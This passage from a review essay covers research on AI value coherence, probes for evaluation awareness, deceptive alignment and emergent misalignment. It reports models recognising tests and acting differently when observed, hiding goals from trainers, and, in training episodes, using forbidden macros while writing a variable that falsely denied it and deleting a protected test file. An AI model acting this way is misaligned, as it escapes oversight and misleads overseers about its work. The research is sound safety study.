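In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) used a more demanding test of coherence. If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved version of A to B. They took 100 outcomes from *Utility Engineering*, wrote seven versions of each, ranging from least to most attractive, and compared every version with 30 other outcomes. A set of seven versions passed if the model never chose a better version less often than a worse one.

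| Model | Series that passed, without reasoning | Series that passed, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The middle-sized model did best in both columns, and the smallest model with reasoning beat the largest without it. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that developers may be making smaller models more coherent by training them on the outputs of larger ones.

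The measure is strict, since one small dip makes the whole series fail. Seven different rates in random order would pass only once in 5,040 times, so even 25.3% is far above chance. But a model that always answers "A" would also pass, because it would choose every version exactly half the time. The results are good evidence that coherence does not rise steadily with size, but weaker evidence of how coherent any one model is.

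Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, asked whether preferences affect behaviour. They first repeated the paired choices with seven models, and fitted utilities predicted an average of 94.4% of the held-out choices. The figure was 93.6% for Qwen3.5-9B, which has 9 billion parameters, and 93.4% for the much larger DeepSeek-V3.2. A model therefore does not need to be very large to make coherent choices on these subjects.

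The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. In the prompt, a sponsor promised to fund a certain outcome if the model's entry won. Each task had two versions, one with an outcome the model ranked high and one with an outcome it ranked low. Other AI models judged the entries without seeing the promise. They preferred the work done for the favoured outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

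The models had room to improve on the ordinary prompt. When they were told that good work was important, their work won 76.8% of comparisons with work from that prompt. Work done for a harmful cause won only 40.5% of comparisons with work done for no stated cause. So the models responded to some consequences, but their own rankings did not predict how well they wrote.

Zhou and Ackerman used outcomes about countries, religions, animals and policies, so they did not test whether a model would work harder for power. They also describe a separate 2026 study in which models' preferences predicted their refusals and their advice about donations, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) cites another study that inferred models' preferences from their behaviour and found them only moderately coherent.

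### Emotion as a comparison

Work on emotion shows how researchers might study power more carefully, because psychologists have already worked out how people group emotions. In *Emergence of Hierarchical Emotion Organization in Large Language Models*, Okawa, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. They gave each model 5,000 sentences, each followed by "The emotion in this sentence is", and recorded the probability of each of 135 emotion words coming next.

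The team treated one emotion as a specific form of another if the broader word was often likely when the specific word was, but less so the other way round. Let C(a, b) be the product of the two words' probabilities, added up over all sentences. Emotion a goes below emotion b if

C(a, b) / Σ C(a, i) > t and C(a, b) / Σ C(i, b) < C(a, b) / Σ C(a, i)

where each sum covers all the emotions i and t is a threshold. Suppose that C is 5 for optimism and joy, that the total for optimism is 10 and that the total for joy is 50. The shares are 0.5 and 0.1, so with a threshold of 0.3, optimism goes below joy.

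The resulting trees had more levels and longer total paths in larger models, and this held for different thresholds. GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, had no meaningful tree, but it is a much older model with different training, so its size may not be the reason. The trees' agreement with human groupings did not rise steadily with model size. Their correlation with a standard wheel of emotions was 0.38 for the 8-billion-parameter model, 0.64 for the 70-billion-parameter model and 0.51 for the largest.

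The main results come from the models' output probabilities. When Okawa and colleagues instead grouped the models' internal representations, larger models again had more levels, but the groups matched human ones less well. The largest model was also poor at fine distinctions, choosing the right one of the 135 words only 15.2% of the time, but the right one of six broad groups 87.1% of the time. Training also affects performance. A version of Mistral-7B trained on social tasks such as negotiation and persuasion recognised surprise 33.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the original model, which is the same size.

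If the concept of power develops in the same way, a small model would have a broad concept of power or status, and larger models would increasingly distinguish between force, authority, expertise and persuasion. Researchers could test this by training probes for each type of power on Pythia models of every size. They would need scenarios that keep wealth and pleasantness constant, and pairs of stories in which two characters swap roles. A small model might pass the test for power in general but confuse a threat with a persuasive argument.

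## Oversight and being tested

Oversight of an AI system is a form of power over it. The overseer can see what the system does and can correct it, retrain it or switch it off. To represent oversight, a model would have to keep track of both the monitoring and the ability to intervene, because a person who reads the logs but can't change anything has little control.

Most research measures something narrower, called evaluation awareness, which is information in a model that distinguishes testing from real use. Tests and oversight often go together, but each can occur without the other.

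| Situation | Is it a test? | Can someone monitor and correct the model? |
|---|---|---|
| A developer runs safety tests before release | Yes | Yes |
| A forgotten program keeps sending exam questions to a model, and nobody reads the answers | Yes | No |
| A company reviews its chatbot's conversations with customers and retrains it | No | Yes |
| A stolen copy answers requests on a server nobody watches | No | No |

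A detector for tests and a detector for oversight would give the same result for the first and last situations and different results for the middle two. Experiments that compare only benchmark questions with ordinary requests cannot distinguish the two concepts.

### The shared method

The standard test set is the "stages oversight" part of the Situational Awareness Dataset, which also contains the self-knowledge questions described earlier. The name "stages oversight" adds to the confusion because the labels record where a prompt comes from, not whether anyone is watching the model or could correct it. Half of the 400 items come from tests and half from real use, such as a request for a lecture on a project-scheduling method. Li and colleagues reuse these items to measure whether a model can tell which stage of its development it is in.

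Nguyen and colleagues set out the method that later studies adopted:

1. Take 203 questions such as "Are you aware you're undergoing an LLM evaluation?", with "yes" and "no" as options A and B.
2. Give the model each question twice, once followed by the answer that means it is being tested and once by the other answer. Record the activation on the answer letter at every layer.
3. At each layer, take the difference of means, "tested" minus "not tested", and scale it to length 1. This gives a direction w.
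4. For each of the 400 items, calculate w · h for every token and average the results.
5. Calculate the AUROC at each layer and report the best one.

In Llama-3.3-70B, this gave the AUROC of 0.816 mentioned earlier. Nguyen and colleagues also applied the direction to existing tests of deception. It classified every prompt in a set about insider trading as test-like, along with 94% of those in a set about deliberate underperformance and 81% of those in a set of role-plays, but only 37% of those in a set of short situations in which an AI has a reason to lie. The model may represent the deception tests as artificial, but the direction may also respond to the format of a prompt, since it sometimes classified ordinary users' requests as test-like when they resembled benchmark mathematics questions.

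### A power law and its counterexamples

Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, used this method on 15 models with 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters. They measured how far the best AUROC was from 0.5 in either direction, so 0.3 and 0.7 both count as 0.2. They concluded that this distance grows with the number of parameters N as a power law:

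|AUROC − 0.5| = cNᵏ

Under this law, each tenfold increase in size multiplies the distance by the same factor. They suggest using it to forecast the evaluation awareness of future models, but the law cannot hold at every size because the distance cannot exceed 0.5.

The models came from four families, with only two sizes of Llama 3.1 and one of GPT-OSS. The trend therefore depends heavily on comparing models from different families, which differ in training as well as size. The GPT-OSS score also depended substantially on the template used to format the conversation.

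Chaudhary and colleagues left the Qwen 2.5 models out of their main analysis. They cited reports that these models had seen benchmark questions during training, and called the models' results anomalous. The results, in an appendix, do not rise with model size. Contamination is a reasonable concern, but leaving out a family that contradicts the trend makes the trend look more general than it is.

*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) included Qwen and sampled more sizes within some families. Manek also asked each model directly whether each item came from an evaluation or from deployment, which a model would get right 50% of the time by guessing. In the table, a depth of 0 is the start of the model and 1 is the end.

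| Model | Parameters (billions) | Best AUROC | Depth of best layer | Correct when asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.711 | 0.33 | 56% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.791 | 0.96 | 49% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3 | 0.792 | 0.97 | 48% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 | 0.690 | 0.56 | 59% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14 | 0.754 | 0.02 | 62% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 32 | 0.730 | 0.03 | 59% |
| Gemma 2 | 2 | 0.756 | 0.89 | 77% |
| Gemma 2 | 9 | 0.660 | 0.98 | 61% |
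| Gemma 2 | 27 | 0.586 | 0.30 | 51% |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 | 0.873 | 0.38 | 51% |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 | 0.694 | 0.43 | 52% |

Neither family with more than two sizes follows a power law. In Gemma 2, the distance from 0.5 shrinks by two thirds from the smallest model to the largest. In Qwen 2.5, the score rises, falls and partly recovers. The smaller Llama model scored highest. When asked directly, it did no better than guessing and gave a usable answer to only 60% of the items.

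The two studies do not directly contradict each other, because they did not test the same generation of any model family. But Manek's results show that a trend across families can hide the opposite trend within one family.

### From late layers to early ones

In Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2, the best layer is near the end of the network in some of the smaller models but much earlier in the largest. Manek tentatively suggests that small models detect tests through local cues and need most of their layers to make the distinction easy to read, while larger models represent it more abstractly, as a property of the whole prompt, and do so in earlier layers. If so, making a test harder would do little to disguise it, because the model would already have the information before it began working on the task.

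This explanation is doubtful because the direction comes from the letter that answers a question about being tested, while the score is an average over all the tokens of an item, most of which have nothing to do with such an answer. A direction that represents "yes, I am being tested" at the answer letter could represent something else on the words of a lecture request. Manek also counts ordinary requests as the positive cases, so an AUROC above 0.5, read literally, means that ordinary requests tend to score higher than tests on a direction that should point towards being tested. Manek therefore uses the AUROC only to measure how well the direction separates the two groups, and does not interpret which group scores higher.

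The problem is most serious in the earliest layers. Qwen2.5-14B has 48 layers, so by Manek's definition its best layer is the first, and Manek recorded activations before each layer's attention step. Before the first attention step, an activation depends only on its own token. If the reported depth is exact, the direction can contain only the difference between the letters A and B. It would then separate tests from requests by the words they contain, and would not be an abstract representation.

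The shift may not be real. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, resampled the items and found that the best layer typically moved across 26% of the network, and in one case across 83%. Many layers score almost equally well, so small changes in the data determine which one scores highest.

### The same models, different prompts

Noël's main experiment explains how careful researchers could find opposite trends. Noël wrote six framings that present a task as a test and six that present it as ordinary use, then paired each test framing with each ordinary-use framing, using identical tasks in all 36 pairs. Each pair gave a direction, which Noël scored on the usual 400 items in four Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters.

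The correlation between the score and the logarithm of model size ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, depending on the wording. It was positive for 21 combinations and negative for 15. With only four models, some of this spread could be noise, but each wording gave a similar trend when Noël scored it on separate halves of the items. Two other model families, Qwen3 and OLMo 2, also showed trends in both directions, though most were positive.

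Directions from the same wording but different tasks were almost identical, with a cosine of 0.9995, while those from different wordings had an average cosine of only 0.37. Differences between the models accounted for just 0.8% of the variation in scores, and the way each model reacted to particular wordings accounted for much more. Adding test items would therefore not help much in ranking the models. Noël estimates that a reliable ranking needs about nine wordings, assuming the models differ as much as published scores imply.

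Noël also built directions that should carry no information about testing, by choosing at random which answer to each original question counted as "tested" and then averaging the differences as before. In the four Qwen models Noël checked, these random directions reached between 70% and 116% of the distance from 0.5 that Manek had reported. The original directions clearly did better than the random ones in only one or two of the models, depending on how the prompts were formatted, and no model showed this advantage under more than one format.

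One reason is that the 400 items are easy to separate without understanding them. Most of the tests are multiple-choice questions, while the other items are real requests. A classifier that only counted words reached an AUROC of 0.993, helped by words such as "choices" in the tests and "write" in the requests. The classifier was trained on labelled items of this kind and the directions were not, so the comparison does not show that word counts work better than a probe. But the result means that a model could separate the items without representing testing. Llama 3.2's score of 0.873 at one billion parameters is therefore less surprising, since a small model can recognise a multiple-choice question.

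The trend Chaudhary and colleagues found held after the only correction Noël could apply. Larger models usually have more layers, and choosing the best of many layers raises the score even for a meaningless direction. Correcting for this reduced the correlation with model size only from 0.60 to 0.56. Noël could not repeat the check on wording for these models, so the trend may be real for Chaudhary and colleagues' prompts but reverse with other prompts.

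### Separating tests from their format

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, tested the role of format in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Devbunova trained a probe to separate benchmark questions from ordinary requests, then had another model rewrite ordinary requests as benchmark questions. The probe classified 94.5% of the rewritten requests as tests, but none of the conversational prompts that stood in for informal tests.

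When the training data included both formats for tests and for ordinary requests, the error on rewritten requests fell to 7.2%, and the probe correctly classified all the informal tests. Devbunova concludes that a probe can learn the context once format no longer predicts it. But the probe could instead have learned to recognise the typical subjects of each data source, because all the ordinary requests, including the rewritten ones, came from a single collection of user conversations, while the informal tests were opening lines from a different dialogue dataset.

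Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, studied what a wider range of models can report. They asked 37 open models, with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, to classify 500 conversations as tests or real use. Models with up to 2 billion parameters were close to chance, and the best, Qwen3-14B, reached an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people. A tenfold increase in size raised AUROC by only about 0.07. Training models of a fixed size to follow instructions raised it by 0.05 to 0.17, so this training can help more than a tenfold increase in size.

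The apparent minimum size applies to what a model can report. Nayan and colleagues' probes, like Manek's, did best on the one-billion-parameter Llama model. Across models, probe scores were almost uncorrelated with performance on the conversations (−0.11). Much of that performance also depended on format. On Devbunova's data, which vary format and context separately, no model scored above 0.622, and the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model fell from 0.676 to 0.508.

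Nayan and colleagues argue that the model's internal representation is more robust than its answers. When they reworded items from the 400-item set, the Gemma model's accuracy fell from 57.5% to 33.8%, while a trained probe kept an AUROC of at least 0.98. But the probe may have relied on subject matter and vocabulary, since word counts alone can almost perfectly separate the original items, and a reworded item can keep its subject and many of its distinguishing words.

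### What developers find in their own models

Developers can examine the internals of commercial models that outside researchers cannot open. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, a report published with the model in 2025, compares an early post-training version of the model with the final one, using the same sparse autoencoder for both. Researchers gave both versions scenarios designed to tempt an AI to misbehave, for example by blackmailing someone. The features whose activity increased most included ones for fake or suspicious content, fictional content and machine-generated text. Feature activity changed very little on ordinary documents like those used in pretraining.

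Both versions are the same size, so post-training must have caused the change. This is clearer evidence than any comparison between model families. However, one set of scenarios closely resembled some that Anthropic had used in training, which may explain part of the change.

The features also affected behaviour. Across 100 of these scenarios, Sonnet 4.5 said it was being tested more than 80% of the time and never misbehaved. When the researchers suppressed these features and other directions related to fiction or testing, the model mentioned tests less often. Suppressing some of them made it misbehave in up to 8–9% of scenarios, while suppressing random features never did. Anthropic points out that recognising a test could remind the model of its ethical principles, so it may not have been behaving well just to pass.

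A feature that represents fake content is not the same as a concept of being tested, let alone of being overseen. Someone can find a chain of emails implausible without wondering who wrote it or why. Suppressing such a feature could also make the model worse at recognising harmful requests. In a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, Anthropic similarly suggested that thinking about tests may be part of how that model spots attempts at misuse, in which case it would also think about tests in real use.

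Steering also has opposite effects in different models. When Nayan and colleagues steered an 8-billion-parameter Llama model towards "evaluation", it complied with more harmful requests, and when they steered it towards "deployment", it complied with fewer. In Claude, suppressing test-related directions made behaviour worse. Either the models learned different associations with tests, or the directions represent different things.

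In the 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic wrote that the model seems largely able to distinguish evaluations from real use in its internal representations, and that this has had modest effects on its behaviour so far. None of these cards gives the number of parameters, so differences between Claude models are not evidence of an effect of size.

### Text about AI in the training data

A fourth feature that became more active in Sonnet 4.5 responds to discussions of AI safety and to websites such as LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write. It was active on emails in one of the blackmail scenarios, and suppressing it made the model less likely to say that it was being tested. The model therefore seems to recognise some tests partly through what it learned from text about AI safety. Plausibly, the feature came from pretraining and post-training strengthened its connection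 with such scenarios, but the comparison began after pretraining, so it cannot confirm where the feature came from.

Manek checked whether models had memorised the 400 items. Given the first 60% of an item, none of the 11 models came close to reproducing the rest. The items were also harder for every model to predict than similar questions from the same dataset, whereas memorised text should be easier. Manek acknowledges that these checks cannot rule out a broader influence from training on text about AI evaluation.

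Such an influence would complicate comparisons of model size. If the quantization model is right, newer small models could learn a concept that only larger ones had before, as people publish more about how they test AI. A researcher could measure this influence by training two models of the same size, removing accounts of AI testing from the data of one, and comparing their representations.

### How close this comes to oversight

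The closest thing to a direction for oversight comes from Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic describes three directions in the model's system card, each derived from pairs of similar prompts. The first contrasts an agent that recognises a test with one that does not. The second contrasts outputs that are monitored or reviewed with outputs that are not. The third contrasts an agent that behaves differently when observed with one that does not.

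Suppressing any of the three in an early version of the model moderately increased misaligned behaviour, mainly cooperation with harmful requests. It also made the model talk less about being tested. The effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation were small.

The monitoring direction covers only part of oversight, because its prompts concern whether anyone is watching and not what that person could do. It may also overlap with the testing direction, since suppressing it reduced talk of tests. To separate the two, researchers would need to try the monitoring direction on monitored conversations with real customers and on tests that nobody reads.

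Two episodes from the training of Mythos Preview also involve the idea of consequences, according to a tool Anthropic used to translate the model's activations into short descriptions. In one, the model had to avoid macros but used them anyway, and created a variable stating that it had not. The tool described this as a signal to "potential checkers". In the other, the model deleted a test file it had been told not to modify. The descriptions mentioned worry about a penalty, although the model's written output never mentioned grading.

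Someone who checks the work and penalises bad behaviour is close to an overseer. But the instructions in the second case mentioned a reward, so the model did not have to work out that someone would grade it. Anthropic also did not test whether these representations affected the model's behaviour. Its sparse autoencoder had no feature for graders, but Anthropic suspects that the autoencoder's dictionary was too small, which would make this another concept that seems absent because of the tool.

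The descriptions indicated that the model recognised an evaluation more often in simulated audits than in real use. In the audits, 7.6% of turns showed any sign of such recognition, and the descriptions indicated it in most of those. In real coding sessions inside the company, they indicated it in only seven of about 2,700 turns. However, a simple contrast direction for testing agreed only weakly with the descriptions, so even in one model, two methods of measuring the narrower concept gave different results.

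Smaller models respond to the prospect of assessment. Nayan and colleagues gave 35 open models harmful requests, and the models complied with 18.0% of them, as judged by an AI. Compliance fell to 13.2% when the prompt said that a grader would assess the response, and to 12.2% when it said that the situation was real. If the models responded only to whether they were in a test, these two statements should have had opposite effects. Both may have reduced compliance by making the request seem more serious, which would not require a concept of oversight.

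There is even less evidence on whether such a concept depends on size. One of Noël's six ways of announcing a test is labelled "oversight". Across the four Qwen models, its score rose with size when Noël contrasted it with one description of ordinary use (a correlation of 0.94) but fell with size when Noël used another description (−0.82).

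## Whether a goal must wait for its concept

The worry that weaker models will give no warning of a dangerous goal rests on a short argument:

1. A model can have a goal about something only if it represents that thing.
2. Models represent power, themselves and human oversight only above some scale.
3. Models at that scale can already conceal their goals.
4. Therefore, weaker models will not reveal such goals first.

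If the three premises are true, weaker models lack the goals and stronger models hide them, so the conclusion follows. The writings closest to this argument each support part of it, and most allow that some failures could be visible.

### Who holds which premise

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger and colleagues (2019) state a version of the first premise. They say that if a trained system searches for ways to achieve an internal goal but cannot faithfully represent the goal its designers intended, it can at best pursue an approximation of the intended goal. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) makes a similar point about evolution, noting that for most of their history humans lacked the concepts needed to aim at genetic fitness. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, expect models to form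 goals in terms of the high-level representations they have learned.

None of these works states the second premise as a claim about parameter count. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that even systems with quite modest capabilities might learn what training rewards, because each piece of that information improves their score. Carlsmith thinks that a sufficiently capable model may already be close to situational awareness after pretraining on text, which here means understanding that it is a model in training and knowing what the training rewards.

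Carlsmith comes nearest to the third premise, but the order of events matters. If a long-term goal forms before situational awareness, there is a period when the goal shows and further training might remove it. If the goal forms afterwards, the model might start hiding it immediately. Carlsmith's account implies different behaviour from different kinds of misaligned model:

| Model | What testers would probably see |
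|---|---|
| Lacks situational awareness | It pursues its goal openly |
| Is aware, but cares only about the current task | It pursues its goal openly, even if this lowers its reward |
| Is aware and has a long-term goal, but gains little by hiding it | It pursues its goal openly |
| Is aware, has a long-term goal and gains by hiding it | It behaves well |

Ngo and colleagues also allow for early failures, writing that models' first attempts to exploit flaws in their feedback may be crude and easy to detect. Cotra (2022), in *Without specific countermeasures*, considers a model that miscalculates and tries to seize power too soon, though developers may not get such a clear warning.

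### What a goal needs from a representation

Ngo and colleagues say that a model plans towards an internally represented goal if it consistently chooses its behaviour by predicting whether that behaviour will lead to favoured outcomes. By this definition, a model with a goal about oversight must apply the concept to the predicted results of its own actions and choose between them on that basis, which requires more than recognising oversight in text.

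A goal therefore requires a concept that the model uses, which is one of the four senses of "represented". A decodable concept is not enough. Even a concept that the model uses may have nothing to do with its goals. For example, the model may use its concept of power only to predict how a story about a coup continues. Templeton and colleagues similarly caution, about the deception features in Claude 3 Sonnet, that knowing about lies is different from lying.

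A goal does not always need a distinct concept. A model that represents only supervision in general could still aim to avoid it, and would then avoid AI oversight too. Whether the concept must be abstract depends on how widely the goal applies. A model that has learned to keep errors out of one log file needs no general concept of oversight, but a model that evades oversight in unfamiliar situations probably does. Ngo and colleagues give a harmless example of a goal that applies widely. OpenAI trained its early assistant InstructGPT to follow instructions in English, and it also followed them in French.

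A model can also appear to have a goal while tracking something much simpler. In an experiment that Ngo and colleagues describe, people rewarded a system for grabbing a ball with a claw. The system learned to place the claw between the camera and the ball, which looked like grasping. It fooled the people judging it without needing a concept of deception or of people, because it only had to learn which claw positions earned a reward.

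Such proxies fail when circumstances change. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a lamp that always turns on ten seconds after someone presses a button. A system whose goal is button presses and one whose goal is light behave identically as long as the button is the only way to turn on the lamp. If someone replaced the button with a switch, only the second system would have a reason to use it. A crude proxy for avoiding oversight would fail in the same way once developers changed how they monitor the model. The first premise is therefore most plausible for goals that survive such changes, which are also the most dangerous ones.

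Power is a special case because a model can seek it without having a goal about it, since most goals are easier to achieve with more resources and options. Ngo and colleagues cite a formal version of this idea by Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021), who define the power of a state as its average value across a wide range of possible goals. In an invented example, one door leads to a choice of three outcomes and another leads to a single outcome. If the value of each outcome is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the best outcome behind the first door has an average value of 0.75, compared with 0.5 for the outcome behind the second.

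- The best of three such numbers averages 3/4, and a single one averages 1/2, so the first door leads to the state with more power.
- Each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be the best, so the best one is behind the first door 75% of the time.

An agent that seeks the best outcome will usually choose the state that gives it more power, even though it represents only its options and their outcomes. Planning to gain power in the real world takes more understanding, but a model without a general concept of power could still work out that money or a password would help with a particular task.

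A goal can also depend on a combination of features. Suppose that a model has one feature for monitoring and one for the ability to intervene, the two parts of oversight, with values m and c that are 1 when the feature is present and 0 otherwise. A single neuron can then calculate

ReLU(m + c − 1)

which is 1 only when both are present. Later layers could use this value to choose actions. A researcher who trained a sparse autoencoder on an earlier layer might find the two features but none for oversight, and wrongly conclude that the model could not have a goal about it.

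The prompt can also supply a concept. Ngo and colleagues mention AutoGPT, a program that lets users adapt a model such as GPT-4 to represent goals and form plans as text. Hubinger and colleagues describe a system that forecasts the prices of technology shares and could learn about its own situation from the data it receives about AI. Similarly, a small model that reads a note about who reviews its work, and when, only has to understand the note to plan around the review. A goal formed this way may disappear with the text, unless the model can save it and read it later.

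Finally, a model may have a goal without representing that it has the goal. Cooney and colleagues think developers could probably train a model that has misaligned goals but isn't aware enough of them to report them, even if it is honest. They add that the most dangerous kinds of misalignment may require this awareness, because the model would need to follow a consistent strategy across many separate conversations without being caught.

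### A threshold that moves

The evidence does not support a single minimum size for concepts of power, the self and oversight. Researchers have hardly tested whether concepts of power and oversight depend on model size, and the relation between size and recognising tests changes direction with the wording of the prompt. Models with one billion parameters can represent some falsehoods and can learn to locate a disturbance in their own activations, although larger models do better on some harder tests.

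Any threshold in parameter count would also change over time. Both lie-detection probes did better on Qwen3.5-4B than on the older Qwen3-32B. Cooney and colleagues cite a capability ranking that places a 2-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model above Llama-3.3-70B, which is 35 times as large. If newer training methods and data can reduce the model size needed for general capability, they may also reduce the size needed for particular concepts.

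One could restate the second premise in terms of capability instead of size. This fits the lie-detection results somewhat better, although the most capable model in that study was not the easiest to read. But a model also needs capability to conceal a goal. To predict whether there will be a warning, researchers would need to know whether models develop the concepts behind a goal before the ability to hide it as their capability rises.

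### Having a goal and hiding it

Hubinger and colleagues call a system deceptively aligned if its only reason for behaving as its trainers want is to protect a different goal. They list three conditions for this. The system's goal must extend beyond the next parameter update. The system must be able to model the fact that training selects it for achieving some objective, and have some idea what that objective is. It must also expect the threat of modification to end eventually. If the first condition fails, the system has no reason to hide its own goal and always pursues it.

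Their example is an agent that wants to reach corner B of a grid, while its trainers want it to reach corner A. It makes two runs during training and three after training. If it goes to B during training, the trainers modify it, and it goes to A in every later run. An agent that knows all this can go to B once during training, or wait and go to B three times afterwards, so it waits.

Now suppose that the agent cannot tell which run it is in, and goes to B with probability p each time. The expected number of visits to B has three parts:

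1. It goes to B on the first run with probability p, which gives one visit.
2. It waits once and then goes to B with probability (1 − p)p, which also gives one visit.
3. It waits twice with probability (1 − p)², and then makes 3p visits on average.

The total is 5p − 7p² + 3p³, which is highest at p = 5/9, or about 0.56. Hubinger and colleagues give a slightly higher figure of about 0.61. At either value, an agent that understands why it should hide its goal, but cannot tell when to, reveals it by going to B at least once during training in at least 80% of cases.

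The agent's goal concerns only a corner of the grid. To hide it, the agent also needs to know that it is in training, what its trainers want and when the training will end. For most goals, concealment seems to need more concepts than the goal itself, so there could be a period when a model has the goal and shows it. Such a period would be shorter or less likely for a goal about escaping oversight, because that goal already involves the concept of someone who watches the model and can change it. The third premise is most plausible for goals of this kind.

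Even a model that has the concepts may lack the skill to use them. The smallest models could not reliably report whether a conversation was a test, even where probes could detect the difference, and the smaller Qwen3 models revealed more when told to hide what they knew. Both results suggest that a small model could have a goal and hide it badly, though neither experiment measured when a model acquires a goal.

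But simple forms of concealment may need very few concepts. Ngo and colleagues mention digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and evolve. Some evolved to recognise when researchers were evaluating them, stopped the unwanted behaviour, and resumed it afterwards. A language model could learn something similar if developers penalised bad behaviour only in conversations with a certain format. It would behave badly in other conversations without having a concept of a developer. This concealment would probably fail when the format changed, but until then it could make a weak model look safe.

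### Misalignment from narrow training

Researchers can look for the components of a harmful disposition by training models on narrow data and checking what else changes. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that this happened in 20% of answers to eight selected questions and 6% of answers to 48 questions chosen in advance. The effect largely disappeared when the same code was framed as material for a security course.

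Small models can show the effect too. Edward Turner and colleagues (2025) produced it in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites their work and that of Soligo and colleagues (2025) as evidence that it occurs across model families, sizes and training methods, including methods that change the weights only very slightly.

However, *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) found a strong link with model size when the training data was code. The researchers fine-tuned 12 open models with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters, once on insecure code and once on secure code. Each model then completed 240 sentences three times, and another AI model scored the completions from 0 to 10, where 10 was fully aligned. The table shows how many points lower the insecure version scored in two repetitions of the experiment. An asterisk means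 the difference was not statistically significant.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | First repetition | Second repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 | 1.34* | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 | 0.99* | 2.06 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 | 0.34* | 1.00 |

The other seven models, with 4 billion to 120 billion parameters, did not show the effect. The correlation between size and the drop in score was 0.67 with GPT-4o included, though its size is an outside estimate. That correlation depended mainly on the models above 200 billion parameters.

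When Schreiber and Goldstein used reckless medical advice instead of code, all 12 models became more misaligned, so the apparent minimum size disappeared. Larger models still changed more, with a correlation of 0.90. Reckless advice is closer than code to the test's questions about harm and safety, so the models may have generalised less than the scores suggest. Only seven of the 12 also became less truthful.

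Results from smaller models are mixed. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a study by Chua and colleagues (2025), in which medical data made Qwen3-32B misaligned in about 42% of cases. The 8-billion-parameter version was misaligned in 0–9%. They also cite a study by Dickson and colleagues (2025) of models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters, in which larger models were, if anything, less misaligned.

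The training method affects how often a model gives misaligned answers, even when the model and data stay the same. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code. When they trained a small set of added weights, 3.4% of answers were misaligned, compared with 0.3% when they updated all the weights. But updating all the weights on bad medical advice produced more than 20% misaligned answers. A low rate in one experiment therefore does not show that a model lacks the representations that misalignment would need.

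### A direction for a bad character

Nadaf looked for these representations in Qwen2.5-14B before any harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf gave the model the same response twice, once after a prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that described the speaker as careful. The difference in activations therefore reflected the description of the speaker. Nadaf used these differences to find a small set of directions for each of four subjects, including code and sports. The sets overlapped by 0.51 on average, on a scale where 1 is complete overlap and random sets score 0.0008.

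Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced the share of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions made no difference. Adding them to the original model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned. Models fine-tuned on different harmful subjects had similar directions, with a similarity of 0.90 compared with 0.11 for the baseline.

These results suggest that the fine-tuning used a representation the model already had. However, removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour it was trained on, so the zero may partly reflect a general failure to learn from the harmful data. Nadaf extracted the directions after post-training, so it is unclear whether they came from pretraining. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence that they could have. The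 activations of both pretrained and post-trained models could predict how aligned the answers to particular questions would be after narrow fine-tuning.

Similar evidence comes from a smaller model. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) compared three versions of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, each trained on different harmful data. The paper ranked attention heads, the separate units in the attention part of a layer, by how much they contributed to the misalignment. Three of the top five were the same in every version.

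Suppressing the shared direction does not always reduce misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt reduced one model's misalignment from 21% to 10% by removing a similar direction after training. But when they steered a model away from the direction during training on bad medical advice, misalignment rose from about 24% to about 50%. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that the effect is sensitive to superficial properties of the training data, such as response length, and finds only limited evidence for stable internal signs of it.

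### What these experiments say about the argument

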